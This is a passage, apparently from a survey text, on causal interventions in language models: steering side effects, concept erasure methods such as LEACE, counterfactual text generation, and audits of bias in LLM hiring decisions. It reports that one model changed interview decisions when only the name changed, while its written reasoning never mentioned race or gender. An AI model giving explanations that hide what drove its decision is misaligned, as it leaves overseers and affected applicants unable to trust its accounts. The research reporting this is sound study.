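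The conference presentation of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* similarly distinguishes finding a pathway that can produce a behavior from finding the one the model normally uses. An edit that works through a dormant pathway shows only that the pathway can produce the behavior.

The researchers propose a remedy for trained edits, such as those from distributed alignment search. Training normally rewards an edit for producing the expected answer. They also reward it for producing activations close to those that occur naturally when the concepts have the desired values. This brought edited activations closer to natural ones and could make the edits work better on unfamiliar inputs. But it requires natural examples of the desired combination of values. To make a model honest but no more cautious with this method, researchers would need examples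 of it being honest and not especially cautious.

### Adjusting for side effects

Researchers may be able to correct for a steering vector's side effects even if nobody can eliminate them. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) want to use steering for experiments on people. For example, to test whether more civil comments at a city council meeting win more agreement, a social scientist could have a steered model write comments with different levels of civility and ask respondents to rate them. Feldman and colleagues warn that steering is "rarely 'surgical'" and may change other features of a comment too.

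After steering, a researcher can measure how strongly the concept appears by comparing the model's activations with the steered feature. If the researcher steers harder and this measure stops rising in proportion, the extra steering is more likely to be changing other concepts.

Researchers usually correct for other differences by comparing comments that are alike in everything except civility. They could describe each comment with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. But a good embedding also records how civil a comment is, so two comments with the same embedding would never differ in civility. A cruder embedding avoids this problem but misses some of the differences they wanted to correct for. Feldman and colleagues propose residualising the embedding, which means removing whatever the measured level of civility can predict and using the remainder for the comparison.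 In simulations with real texts and artificial outcomes, this estimated effects consistently better than using the full embedding.

Residualising has a limit. In an invented example, a comment's rating is 0.05 points per word, plus 2 points if the comment is civil.

| Comment | Words | Rating | Words compared with group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, shorter | 110 | 7.5 | −10 |
| Civil, longer | 130 | 8.5 | +10 |
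| Uncivil, shorter | 90 | 4.5 | −10 |
| Uncivil, longer | 110 | 5.5 | +10 |

Comparing the two comments of 110 words gives the right answer, 7.5 − 5.5 = 2. Residualising subtracts the word count that civility predicts, which is the group average, and leaves the values in the last column. Comparing comments with the same value in that column gives 7.5 − 4.5 = 3 or 8.5 − 5.5 = 3. The extra point comes from the 20 words that steering added along with civility. Residualising therefore solves the lack of comparable comments, but it counts any side effect that rises and falls with the concept as part of the treatment.

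*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for side effects by making an imperfect change twice. It studies reward models, which score a language model's responses and often guide its training. One could measure how much positive sentiment raises the score by having a language model rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and comparing the scores. But the rewriter tends to fix typing errors as well. Suppose the reward is 3 points for positive sentiment plus 1 point for having no errors.

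| Text | Sentiment | Errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 4 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 1 |

The first rewrite gives an estimate of 4 points for the effect of sentiment. Comparing the two rewrites gives 4 − 1 = 3, which is correct because neither contains errors. Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer on average if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to the concept's effect without interacting with it. If errors lower the reward more in positive reviews than in negative ones, the comparison measures the effect of sentiment in error-free texts, which may differ from its effect in the originals.

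Steering researchers could do something similar by comparing a push along the honesty vector with an equal push in the opposite direction. If both pushes make the text slightly less coherent, that effect cancels out in the comparison. A change in caution doesn't cancel out if caution rises with one push and falls with the other. Neither double rewriting nor residualising can separate a concept from a side effect that always accompanies it. To separate honesty from caution, researchers need texts in which one appears without the other.

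*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes checking whether a concept can be isolated before estimating anything. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in that concept and looks for a few directions that capture how the model's activations differ within the pairs. These directions should explain most of the variation, stay stable when the researcher uses only half the pairs, track people's ratings of the concept, and not track other things such as length. If the directions fail these checks badly, the researcher reports that the model has no clean subspace for the concept instead of claiming to have isolated it.

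Even if the checks succeed, the result is only the effect of moving along those directions in that model. Sood says explicitly that it is not a universal effect of the human concept. The checks also cover only activations at the layers the researcher has chosen. The experiment with generated sentences showed that features can look separate at those layers and interfere with each other later, so a careful researcher would also test what changes downstream.

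### What each view has to accept

These findings fit Hernán's position best, because a claim only about the effect of a specified vector still holds if that vector turns out to have side effects. But they make it harder to extend the claim to a family of vectors, because vectors that have the same effect on one outcome can differ in their effects on others.

Pearl can attribute the side effects to the vector and maintain that honesty has an effect of its own, but he then needs a way to estimate that effect. Reber et al. and Feldman et al. offer the kind of correction he would want, but both corrections depend on assumptions about side effects that the behaviour of one steered model can't confirm. Testing whether prompting, steering and fine-tuning agree has the same problem, because the methods can share a side effect.

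Someone who takes the constitutive view would question the idea of a side effect. A selectivity score requires a list of concepts that should not change. The grammar supplied that list for tense and sentiment, but no grammar determines whether an applicant's career should stay the same when a researcher edits gender. A vector that shifts both might be fat-handed on one account of gender and accurate on another. Even so, if a gender vector also changes how a model assesses spelling, few people would call that change part of gender.

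Causal abstraction allows many vectors to have the same effect, because an alignment can map them all to one value, as it maps crimson and scarlet to red. Side effects make the translation more complicated. An edit that raises both honesty and caution corresponds to setting two variables in the simple model, and predictions based only on honesty will be wrong wherever caution matters. Since edits at random heads also succeeded, a change in the model's answers is not enough to show that a particular head holds the honesty variable.

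Pragmatists can ignore which vector is the real one, but they have to consider side effects, because these affect customers. The study of stereotypes is the most awkward result for this view, since steering there mainly suppressed outputs that nobody had wanted to change. Judging whether an edit works also requires deciding what it must leave unchanged and measuring that, so pragmatists need a list of neighbouring concepts almost as much as their critics do.

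## Whether erasing a concept removes it

Someone who claims to have erased gender from a model's activations can test this by training a probe to predict gender from the edited activations. This seems easier than checking that a concept has increased, but a failed probe doesn't prove that gender is gone, because a different probe may succeed. Researchers have repeatedly recovered concepts that others had reported removing.

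### Debiased word vectors

Researchers first tried erasure on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that one set of vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's bias by its component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then set the component along a gender direction to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse".

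In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender information that this debiasing had left behind. They took the 5,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly towards male or female and trained a nonlinear classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them. It predicted the original lean of the other 4,000 with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent before debiasing. They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using gender labels, and the clusters matched the original split with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

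The edit changed one direction but hardly changed which words were close together. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". A hiring program that learned to mark down one of these words could easily mark down the others.

It is debatable whether the classifier found gender. "Nurse" and "caregiver" describe similar jobs, so their vectors must be similar to be useful. The classifier may have recognised topics that lean towards one gender. Those topics count as remaining gender information only if such associations are part of gender, which is the claim made in the constitutive argument.

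### Repeated projection

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection. A researcher trains a linear probe for the concept, projects out the direction the probe uses, trains another probe on the result, and repeats this until new probes can't detect the concept. Elazar and colleagues used this method for amnesic probing, in which researchers erase a concept and measure how much worse the model does at its usual task. If a model gets much worse at filling in missing words after researchers erase information about parts of speech, it was presumably using that information.

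This inference is sound only if the procedure removes the concept and little else. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a probe could still detect parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already shown, in theory and in experiments, that the method also damages useful features other than the concept, so a drop in performance might come from that damage.

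### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the many rounds with one formula. It rests on a theorem about activations x and labels z, such as 1 for women and 0 for men. Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

1. No linear predictor of z has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
2. Every class has the same mean activation.
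3. Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.

A loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is convex if the loss for predicting the average of any two values is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is the loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

Linear predictors can't beat a constant guess when the classes have equal means, because the loss is convex. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.2 for one woman and 0.8 for another, when the right answer for both is 1. The squared errors, 0.64 and 0.04, average 0.34, while an output of 0.5 for both would give an error of only 0.25. In general, replacing a predictor's outputs with their average within each class never increases the loss. A linear predictor's average output for a class is its output at the class's mean activation. If the classes have the same mean, this average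 is the same for everyone, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor. If the means differ, a predictor whose output changes slightly along the direction between them beats the constant. The third condition follows because, with two classes, the covariance is the difference in means multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in one class.

To make the means equal, LEACE applies this edit:

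r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the activations. W rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that covaries with the label, which for two classes lies along a single direction. W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

Of all affine edits that meet the conditions, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. Park and colleagues showed that the shortest edit to a single activation can depend on the choice of coordinates. LEACE avoids this problem on average, because the same edit is smallest whichever inner product is used to measure distance.

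The invented job applicants from the discussion of gender illustrate the formula. Each applicant's first number reflected names and pronouns, and the second reflected careers. Seven out of eight applicants had a career typical of their sex. If half the applicants are women, the formula sets the first number to 0 and subtracts 0.75 times the first number's original value from the second.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Before | After LEACE |
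|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, career typical of women | 7/16 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.25) |
| Woman, career typical of men | 1/16 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.75) |
| Man, career typical of women | 1/16 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.75) |
| Man, career typical of men | 7/16 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.25) |

The women's second numbers now average 7/8 × 0.25 − 1/8 × 1.75 = 0, and the men's also average 0. The average squared change is 1.56, compared with 1.72 for the earlier edit based on biographies. A linear probe trained in the usual way would give every applicant a 50 per cent chance of being a woman. But anyone who has seen the table can still tell each applicant's gender from the last column.

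### What other predictors can still read

A concept can also meet all three conditions before anyone erases it. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if the model represents a claim as true and −1 if it represents the claim as false. The second number is 1 if the model is about to affirm the claim and −1 if it is about to deny it. Honest answers (class A) then have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and dishonest answers (class B) have (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

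Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves all four activations unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from them. But multiplying the two numbers in each activation gives 1 for honest answers and −1 for dishonest ones. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could compute something like this product, so the theorem does not limit the model in the same way it limits linear probes.

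*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes could still detect an attribute after erasure, using four image models and 85 pairs of face attributes. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random face with the attribute above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the faces used to fit the edit. On new faces, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554 because the average representations of faces with and without the attribute were no longer exactly equal. Nonlinear probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on new faces. These results may not carry over to language models, but they show that a linear probe's score of 0.5 on the original data doesn't guarantee that the attribute has been removed.

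Even a linear probe can predict gender after LEACE if it is applied to one career at a time. In the table, a positive score after LEACE means a career typical of women, and men score 1.5 higher than women within each kind of career. Most of the women have careers with positive scores, so the overall averages for men and women can match only if women score lower than men within at least one kind of career. He and colleagues prove that whenever gender and career are associated, an edit that equalises the overall means must either leave gender linearly readable within some career or remove the linear information about careers.

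This may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues got with BERT. They erased gender from the activations for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between how often the classifier recognised the profession of women and of men who had the same job. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent and the gap rose to 0.158. The classifier had found other differences between men and women in the same profession.

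One could equalise the means within each profession instead, but the overall means would then differ. He et al. tried this on chest X-rays, aiming to detect collapsed lungs while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. Ordinary LEACE lowered a linear detector's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, whereas erasing within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. After either edit, the best probes found chest tubes within a diagnosis about equally well, scoring 0.77. Ordinary LEACE had mainly hidden the association between tubes and collapsed lungs, which anyone who knew the diagnosis could still use.

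### How much the erased part held

LEACE still improves on the repeated projection used in amnesic probing, because it removes only 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. LEACE affected BERT's performance most at layer 11, whereas repeated projection affected it most at layer 6. Researchers who had used only repeated projection would have drawn a different conclusion about where BERT uses grammar.

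Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models, working forwards so that each edit took account of the previous ones. They measured the damage in bits per byte of text, where higher means worse predictions. LLaMA-13B's score rose from 0.66 to 1.84 with LEACE and to 3.26 with an earlier linear method. Removing random directions left it at 0.66. The earlier method would therefore have greatly overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

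LEACE may overstate it too, because it removes whatever covaries linearly with the labels. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example based on the work of Kumar and colleagues. One axis of a model's activations encodes whether a verb is singular or plural, and a second encodes which verb it is. In the model's texts, "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural, and 70 per cent of the verbs are "goes". Erasing only the first axis is the correct intervention, but anyone who knows the verb can still infer its number, so the second axis carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing every trace of number would therefore require erasing which verb it is as well.

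Guerner and colleagues therefore measure information after breaking the correlation. They combine the number component of one activation with the remaining components of another, as though the two were independent, so that "go" appears in the plural too. If they erased the right part, the remaining components now carry no information about number. They also ask whether the erased part holds all the information about the concept, whether it holds anything else, and whether the remaining components keep everything unrelated to the concept.

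By these measures, the single direction that LEACE found for grammatical number in English verbs held much of the information about number, and erasing it left other information relatively unaffected. Guerner and colleagues could also use one direction to control whether two models wrote singular or plural verbs, but they could not control grammatical gender in French this way.

This is a better test than a probe, but the recombined activations may never occur in ordinary use, which is also a concern with other unnatural activations. The test also requires knowing which correlations are accidental. A verb's number is clearly distinct from its meaning, but people don't agree on which correlations between gender and careers are accidental.

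### Erasing against every predictor

Adding the product as a third number and erasing it does not hide honesty in the four-point example. The class means are then (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so LEACE sets the third number to zero, but the first two numbers remain and anyone can multiply them again. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, find this flaw in earlier methods that map activations to a larger set of features and erase linearly there. To stop every predictor from using the activation to predict the label, the two must be statistically independent. The paper's method therefore repeatedly trains a network to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only if they are independent.

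*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an edit that makes activations independent of a concept can keep at most the information they hold beyond that concept. For example, four equally likely activations hold 2 bits. If two of them belong to women and two to men, gender accounts for 1 bit, so the edit can keep at most 1 bit. It can reach this limit because the two groups have the same pattern of probabilities. If the women's activations were split 50–50 and the men's 90–10, the edit would have to send some of the men's activations to randomly chosen values, which would lose information.

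An edit can reach the limit and still lose the information we want to keep. Suppose the four activations represent a female nurse, a female engineer, a male nurse and a male engineer. One edit could give both nurses one value and both engineers another. A second edit could give the female nurse and the male engineer one value, and the female engineer and the male nurse another. Both edits remove gender completely and keep 1 bit, but the second also removes occupation.

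Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions that deal with both problems. They train an encoder to turn each activation into a code that is independent of gender, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the gender label. If the code is fully independent of gender and the decoder rebuilds the activation perfectly, the code keeps as much information as any gender-independent code computed from the activation could. They can also change the gender represented in an activation by giving the decoder the other label. For this to work exactly, they need an assumption that rules out giving female nurses the same code as male engineers. The assumption holds if, for example, 70 per cent of each sex are nurses and 30 per cent engineers, because that shared code would then apply to 70 per cent of women but only 30 per cent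 of men, and so would depend on gender.

Their theory also assumes that everything in the activation besides gender is independent of gender. That is false for careers, and probably for most other things that make people want to erase gender. Simai and colleagues tested the assumption by simulating a label that depended more and more strongly on one of three hidden numbers. Probes for the label stayed near chance, and the two unrelated numbers remained recoverable, but the related one gradually became unrecoverable. Erasing gender with this method would presumably remove some information about careers as well.

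It nevertheless works much better than earlier methods. On BERT's activations for biographies, it reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about 56 per cent, where always guessing "male" would score about 54. A classifier could still identify a person's profession 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method at a similar level of erasure.

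Training doesn't always reach the ideal conditions, though, and a failed probe rules out only the kind of predictor tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, it isn't feasible to erase a concept so that no nonlinear predictor can recover it while preserving the rest of the information. In the worst case, an activation could contain the label in encrypted form.

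### Removing traces of a label

Even a perfect edit only makes a model's representations independent of a particular set of labels. In two of Simai and colleagues' tests, the concept is race, but the labels record whether a tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English, which they point out is a proxy for race. Perfectly erasing the dialect labels might leave a name or a neighbourhood untouched if it was related to race but not to dialect.

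Editing a model's activations can also make the original concept easier to detect. On Llama-2-7B, probes recovered the gender in a biography 78.1 per cent of the time from unedited activations. After Simai and colleagues added a steering vector towards the other gender, newly trained probes recovered the original gender 99.3 per cent of the time, probably because the direction of the added vector revealed it. The edited model strongly preferred words of the new gender, so someone who looked only at its next word might have thought the original gender was gone.

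If no predictor in a class that is expressive enough relative to the model can recover a concept, the model can't use it either. Linear probes aren't expressive enough to support this conclusion. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the concept. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that part of their steering vectors recorded how unexpected a sentence was given its verb, but this part didn't affect the model's later choices.

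Erasing a concept from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model lacks the concept. Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the judges can't see whether a violinist is a woman, but the judges still know what a woman is. Editing activations is similar because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model may also infer gender again in a later layer from other words in the text, which is a reason to erase it at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did. Showing that the model no longer had the concept would require evidence that it couldn't define gender, recognise it in unfamiliar texts or reason about it when asked.

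### What this text would have been

An applicant whom a model has assessed unfavourably might ask how the assessment would have read if the company had erased gender from the model. The company can run the edited model on the same application, but some of the words in the new assessment may differ only by chance. On Pearl's ladder, editing the model is an intervention, while asking how one particular text would have turned out is a counterfactual question.

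Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, answer the second question by separating the model's calculations from the randomness in sampling. They add a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to the logit of each possible next token and choose the token with the highest total. This gives every token exactly its usual probability of being chosen. They can then edit the model, keep the random numbers the same and see what changes.

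Nobody has recorded these numbers for a text that already exists, so the researchers sample only from random numbers that would have led the original model to write that text.

Suppose the logits are 2 for "he" and 1 for "she", so the model writes "he" 73 per cent of the time. After an edit that makes both logits 1.5, the model writes "she" half the time, whatever the original text said. The counterfactual answer depends on the original word. If it was "she", it would have stayed "she", because the edit only made that word more likely. If it was "he", there is a 32 per cent chance that it would have been "she".

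These figures depend on the assumption that the program picks words by adding random noise to the logits. Other sampling methods can produce the same probabilities but imply different counterfactuals, so the model's outputs can't show which one the program uses. Someone would have to look at how the program samples words.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues applied the method to GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B and found that common edits had considerable side effects. For instance, edits aimed at gender also changed how the models completed unrelated texts. The random numbers were the same before and after the edits, so these changes came from the edits rather than chance.

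From such a comparison, the applicant can learn what the model would have written after a specified edit, but not what a model that had never learned about gender would have written. To find that out, someone would have to specify what text such a model would have learned from instead.

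## What it takes to show that a model has been made unbiased

A company that screens job applicants with a language model may want to tell them that the model is unbiased. This claim could mean that the model's verdict on a résumé stays the same when only the name and pronouns change. It could also mean that nothing the model infers about an applicant's race affects the verdict, whatever clues it relies on. Or it could mean that real applicants from different groups get interviews at fair rates, given the differences in qualifications that ought to count.

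A model can be unbiased in one sense and biased in another. If a model ignored names but marked down Howard University graduates because it inferred they were Black, it would pass a test that swaps applicants' names and still use race. A model that marked down every rare name would fail the same test without inferring anyone's race. A model that selected only applicants with ten unbroken years of work for interviews would treat all names alike but reject many mothers.

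### Résumés for a job at Meta

Karvonen and Marks tested mainly for equal treatment. They took 111 résumés of IT workers, gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In a simple version of the task, four open models had average gaps between groups of less than 2 percentage points.

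The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and sometimes by telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent. With the same warnings in place, gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page made little difference.

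Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience and leadership. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and a mostly military background. Changing the name or pronouns changed this model's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender.

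The edit shifts the race and gender components to their midpoints at every layer. Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, not from the résumés. They also divided each neuron's average difference by how much that neuron usually varies, which reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. The formula computes both shifts from the original activation and adds them, so both components reach their midpoints exactly only if the directions are at right angles. If the directions' dot product were 0.2 and an applicant's gender component were 3 units above its midpoint, the race component would end up 0.6 units below its midpoint.

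The table gives interview rates with Meta's careers page in the prompt, averaged over the four warnings. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.48 |
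| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.71 |

The edit brought the average gap below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The largest remaining gap, between men and women in Mistral, was 2.4 points, down from 6.8.

These averages make the edit look slightly better than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the warnings left small race gaps in favour of Black applicants and the fourth left a gap of 2.7 points in favour of White applicants. The average gap is 0.2 points, but the typical gap, ignoring direction, is 1.6. Under one warning, the same model's gender gap rose from 3.6 points to 5.4. A 5.4-point gap is only 12 decisions out of 222, so it could partly be chance.

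Karvonen and Marks attribute the change in overall interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That fits Mistral, whose interview rate for Black applicants after the edit was about the same as its earlier rate for White applicants. But closing a gap would normally bring both groups to a rate between the two old ones, and Gemma-3 12B's rate after the edit was 67 per cent for both groups, well above the earlier 59 per cent for the group it favoured. The edit probably also changed something else that affects hiring decisions, such as how strict the model is.

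### Flipped decisions

A model can approve applicants from two groups at the same rate even when names change its decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the application with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in approval rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 points, but the name changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 per cent. If those 1,396 pairs had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, but the name would still have changed the decision in all of them.

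GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. The newer ones either had no significant race gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender, so by this measure it treated the groups equally without an edit. However, these prompts included little more than the firm, job title and location. Karvonen and Marks found that models could pass a simple test like this and fail once the prompt described a company's culture.

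Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used a measure in which decisions that favor different races don't cancel out. They gave a model the same profile under Asian, Black, Latino and White names, scored each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four results. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, multiplied by 100, and it ranges from 0 to 50. Suppose a model accepts one of two profiles only under the White name and the other only under the Black name. The gap between White and Black acceptance rates is zero, but the bias score is 43.

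But a model that rejects everyone scores a perfect 0. Gemma 2B did this when the prompt disavowed affirmative action, so Nguyen and Tan also report how much the acceptance rate changes.

Some flips may have nothing to do with race, because replacing one White-sounding name with another could also change a close decision. An auditor could count how often that happens and compare it with the number of flips between groups. Without such a count, Karvonen and Marks's results support only a claim that Black and White applicants, and men and women, are treated equally on average. The claim is also limited to IT jobs, four open models and the company settings they tried.

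### A race subspace tied to its prompt

Nguyen and Tan also tried to remove racial bias by editing activations, with less success. They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace of Gemma 2B's activations where swapping values between two applicants had the same effect as swapping their names. The subspace took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. They then replaced every applicant's values in that subspace with the average. This lowered the bias score by 57 per cent for university admissions and 38 per cent for hiring. In admissions, Black applicants went from the lowest acceptance rate of the four groups to the highest.

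Projecting the subspace out worked better for admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Projecting out 500 random dimensions also made it reject everyone, so the rejections probably came from general damage to the model.

The subspace found for admissions also worked for hiring, where it reduced the bias score by 63 per cent. It failed when the researchers presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and the acceptance rate fell from 41 per cent to 4 per cent. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias, but so did replacing the model's whole activation at that layer with an average. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the subspace represented race. Results for a small Llama model were even worse.

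Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures, which is one reason they took their directions from texts unlike the résumés, and their edit carried over well to the résumés. They used larger models, a single direction for each attribute and edits at every layer, but nobody has established which of these differences mattered. A trained subspace of 500 dimensions may have more room to pick up features of one prompt than a single direction does.

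### Howard and Morehouse, Georgetown and Emory

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding a line that said the applicant was active in the alumni tech network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta. The researchers considered all four broadly comparable academically. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse by an average of 2.4 to 7.6 points, depending on the model. After it, no model's average gap was larger than 2.2 points.

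Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus. Their strongest evidence that the models were responding to race is that the edit greatly reduced the effect using a race direction derived from unrelated texts. This inference requires the edit to change only race, since an edit that also changed prestige might have removed an effect of prestige instead.

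This result is open to doubt, partly because the edit shifts gender as well as race, and Morehouse is a men's college. The models tended to favour women, so the gender shift can't easily explain why they preferred Morehouse, but repeating the test with the race direction alone would remove the complication. The jump in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate also suggests that the edit changes more than race. A good MMLU score doesn't rule this out, because a model could still answer chemistry questions well while no longer taking a college's prestige into account.

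Canby, Davies and colleagues propose two measures of an edit in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes others). They measure both with separate probes, trained on data in which the properties are independent. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.6 scores 0.72. In tests on BERT's representation of whether nouns were singular or plural, every method traded some completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. *MANCE* (2026) counts lost accuracy on a control concept as damage, and compares erasure methods at the same permitted level of damage.

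For the college test, prestige and region could serve as control concepts. To test prestige, researchers could compare Georgetown with a less prestigious, mostly White college in Washington. If the model prefers Georgetown both before and after the edit, the edit has preserved the effect of prestige. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's 7.6-point preference for Howard and Morehouse became a 2.2-point preference for Georgetown and Emory. This could be a small prestige effect that the race effect had hidden, or it could be chance.

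Someone who follows Hernán would drop the word "racial" but keep the finding, because the added line and the edit are both specified exactly and the edit reduces the line's effect. Someone who follows Pearl would draw one path from the college to the verdict through inferred race and another through prestige. If the edit blocks only the path through race, which is still in question, and the effects add, that path accounted for nearly 10 points in Gemma-3 12B, close to the 10.3-point gap between Black and White names.

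On the constitutive view, race and college may not be separate things to choose between. Howard opened in 1867, when most American colleges excluded Black students, and having gone there may be part of what being Black means in the United States. A change in how the model treats Howard would then be part of a race edit rather than a side effect. Prestige would also be a doubtful control, because the relative standing of Howard and Georgetown partly reflects the same history. The constitutive view would make the result easier to describe as racial, but the result would no longer show that the model had inferred the applicant's race, as a further fact, from the college.

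Causal abstraction suggests comparing the two ways of changing race. Mossé and colleagues said that changing a name and changing Harvard to Howard count as the same intervention only if they have similar effects. In three of the models, changing the college had between two-thirds and three-quarters of the effect of changing the name, and in Gemma-2 27B it had a slightly larger effect. Treating the two as one variable would therefore give roughly right predictions. A pragmatist could accept the edit without settling these questions, but would want to know that Gemma-3 12B now selects about a quarter more people for interviews.

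Name swaps have a similar weakness. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out that names also convey education, income and citizenship. They gave résumés a group-specific name and a clause about affiliations, and they say that when results differ between groups, they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of the clause's content.

### Disability, job adverts and pay

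The edit covered two attributes with two values each. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) describes a much broader test, in which 29 models chose among candidates for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. The profiles explicitly stated gender, race and disability. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. These figures are relative, so a 13 per cent increase would raise a selection rate of 40 per cent to about 45 per cent.

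The researchers also compared ten models before and after the training that adapts them to human preferences. That training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. It also made the effects depend more on qualifications. Women and Black candidates gained more from the same skills and experience but lost more when their profiles gave no work experience, so an average gap can hide large differences between applicants.

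Karvonen and Marks didn't test disability, and shifting race and gender to their midpoints might leave a penalty against disabled applicants unchanged. A company could truthfully report near-zero gaps for race and gender while its model still rated disabled applicants lower.

The direction of bias also depends on the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models on adverts written in different styles. Adverts full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. A midpoint edit should in principle reduce a gap in either direction. But the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests were in the opposite direction, so those tests don't directly show that the edit would work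 on adverts like these.

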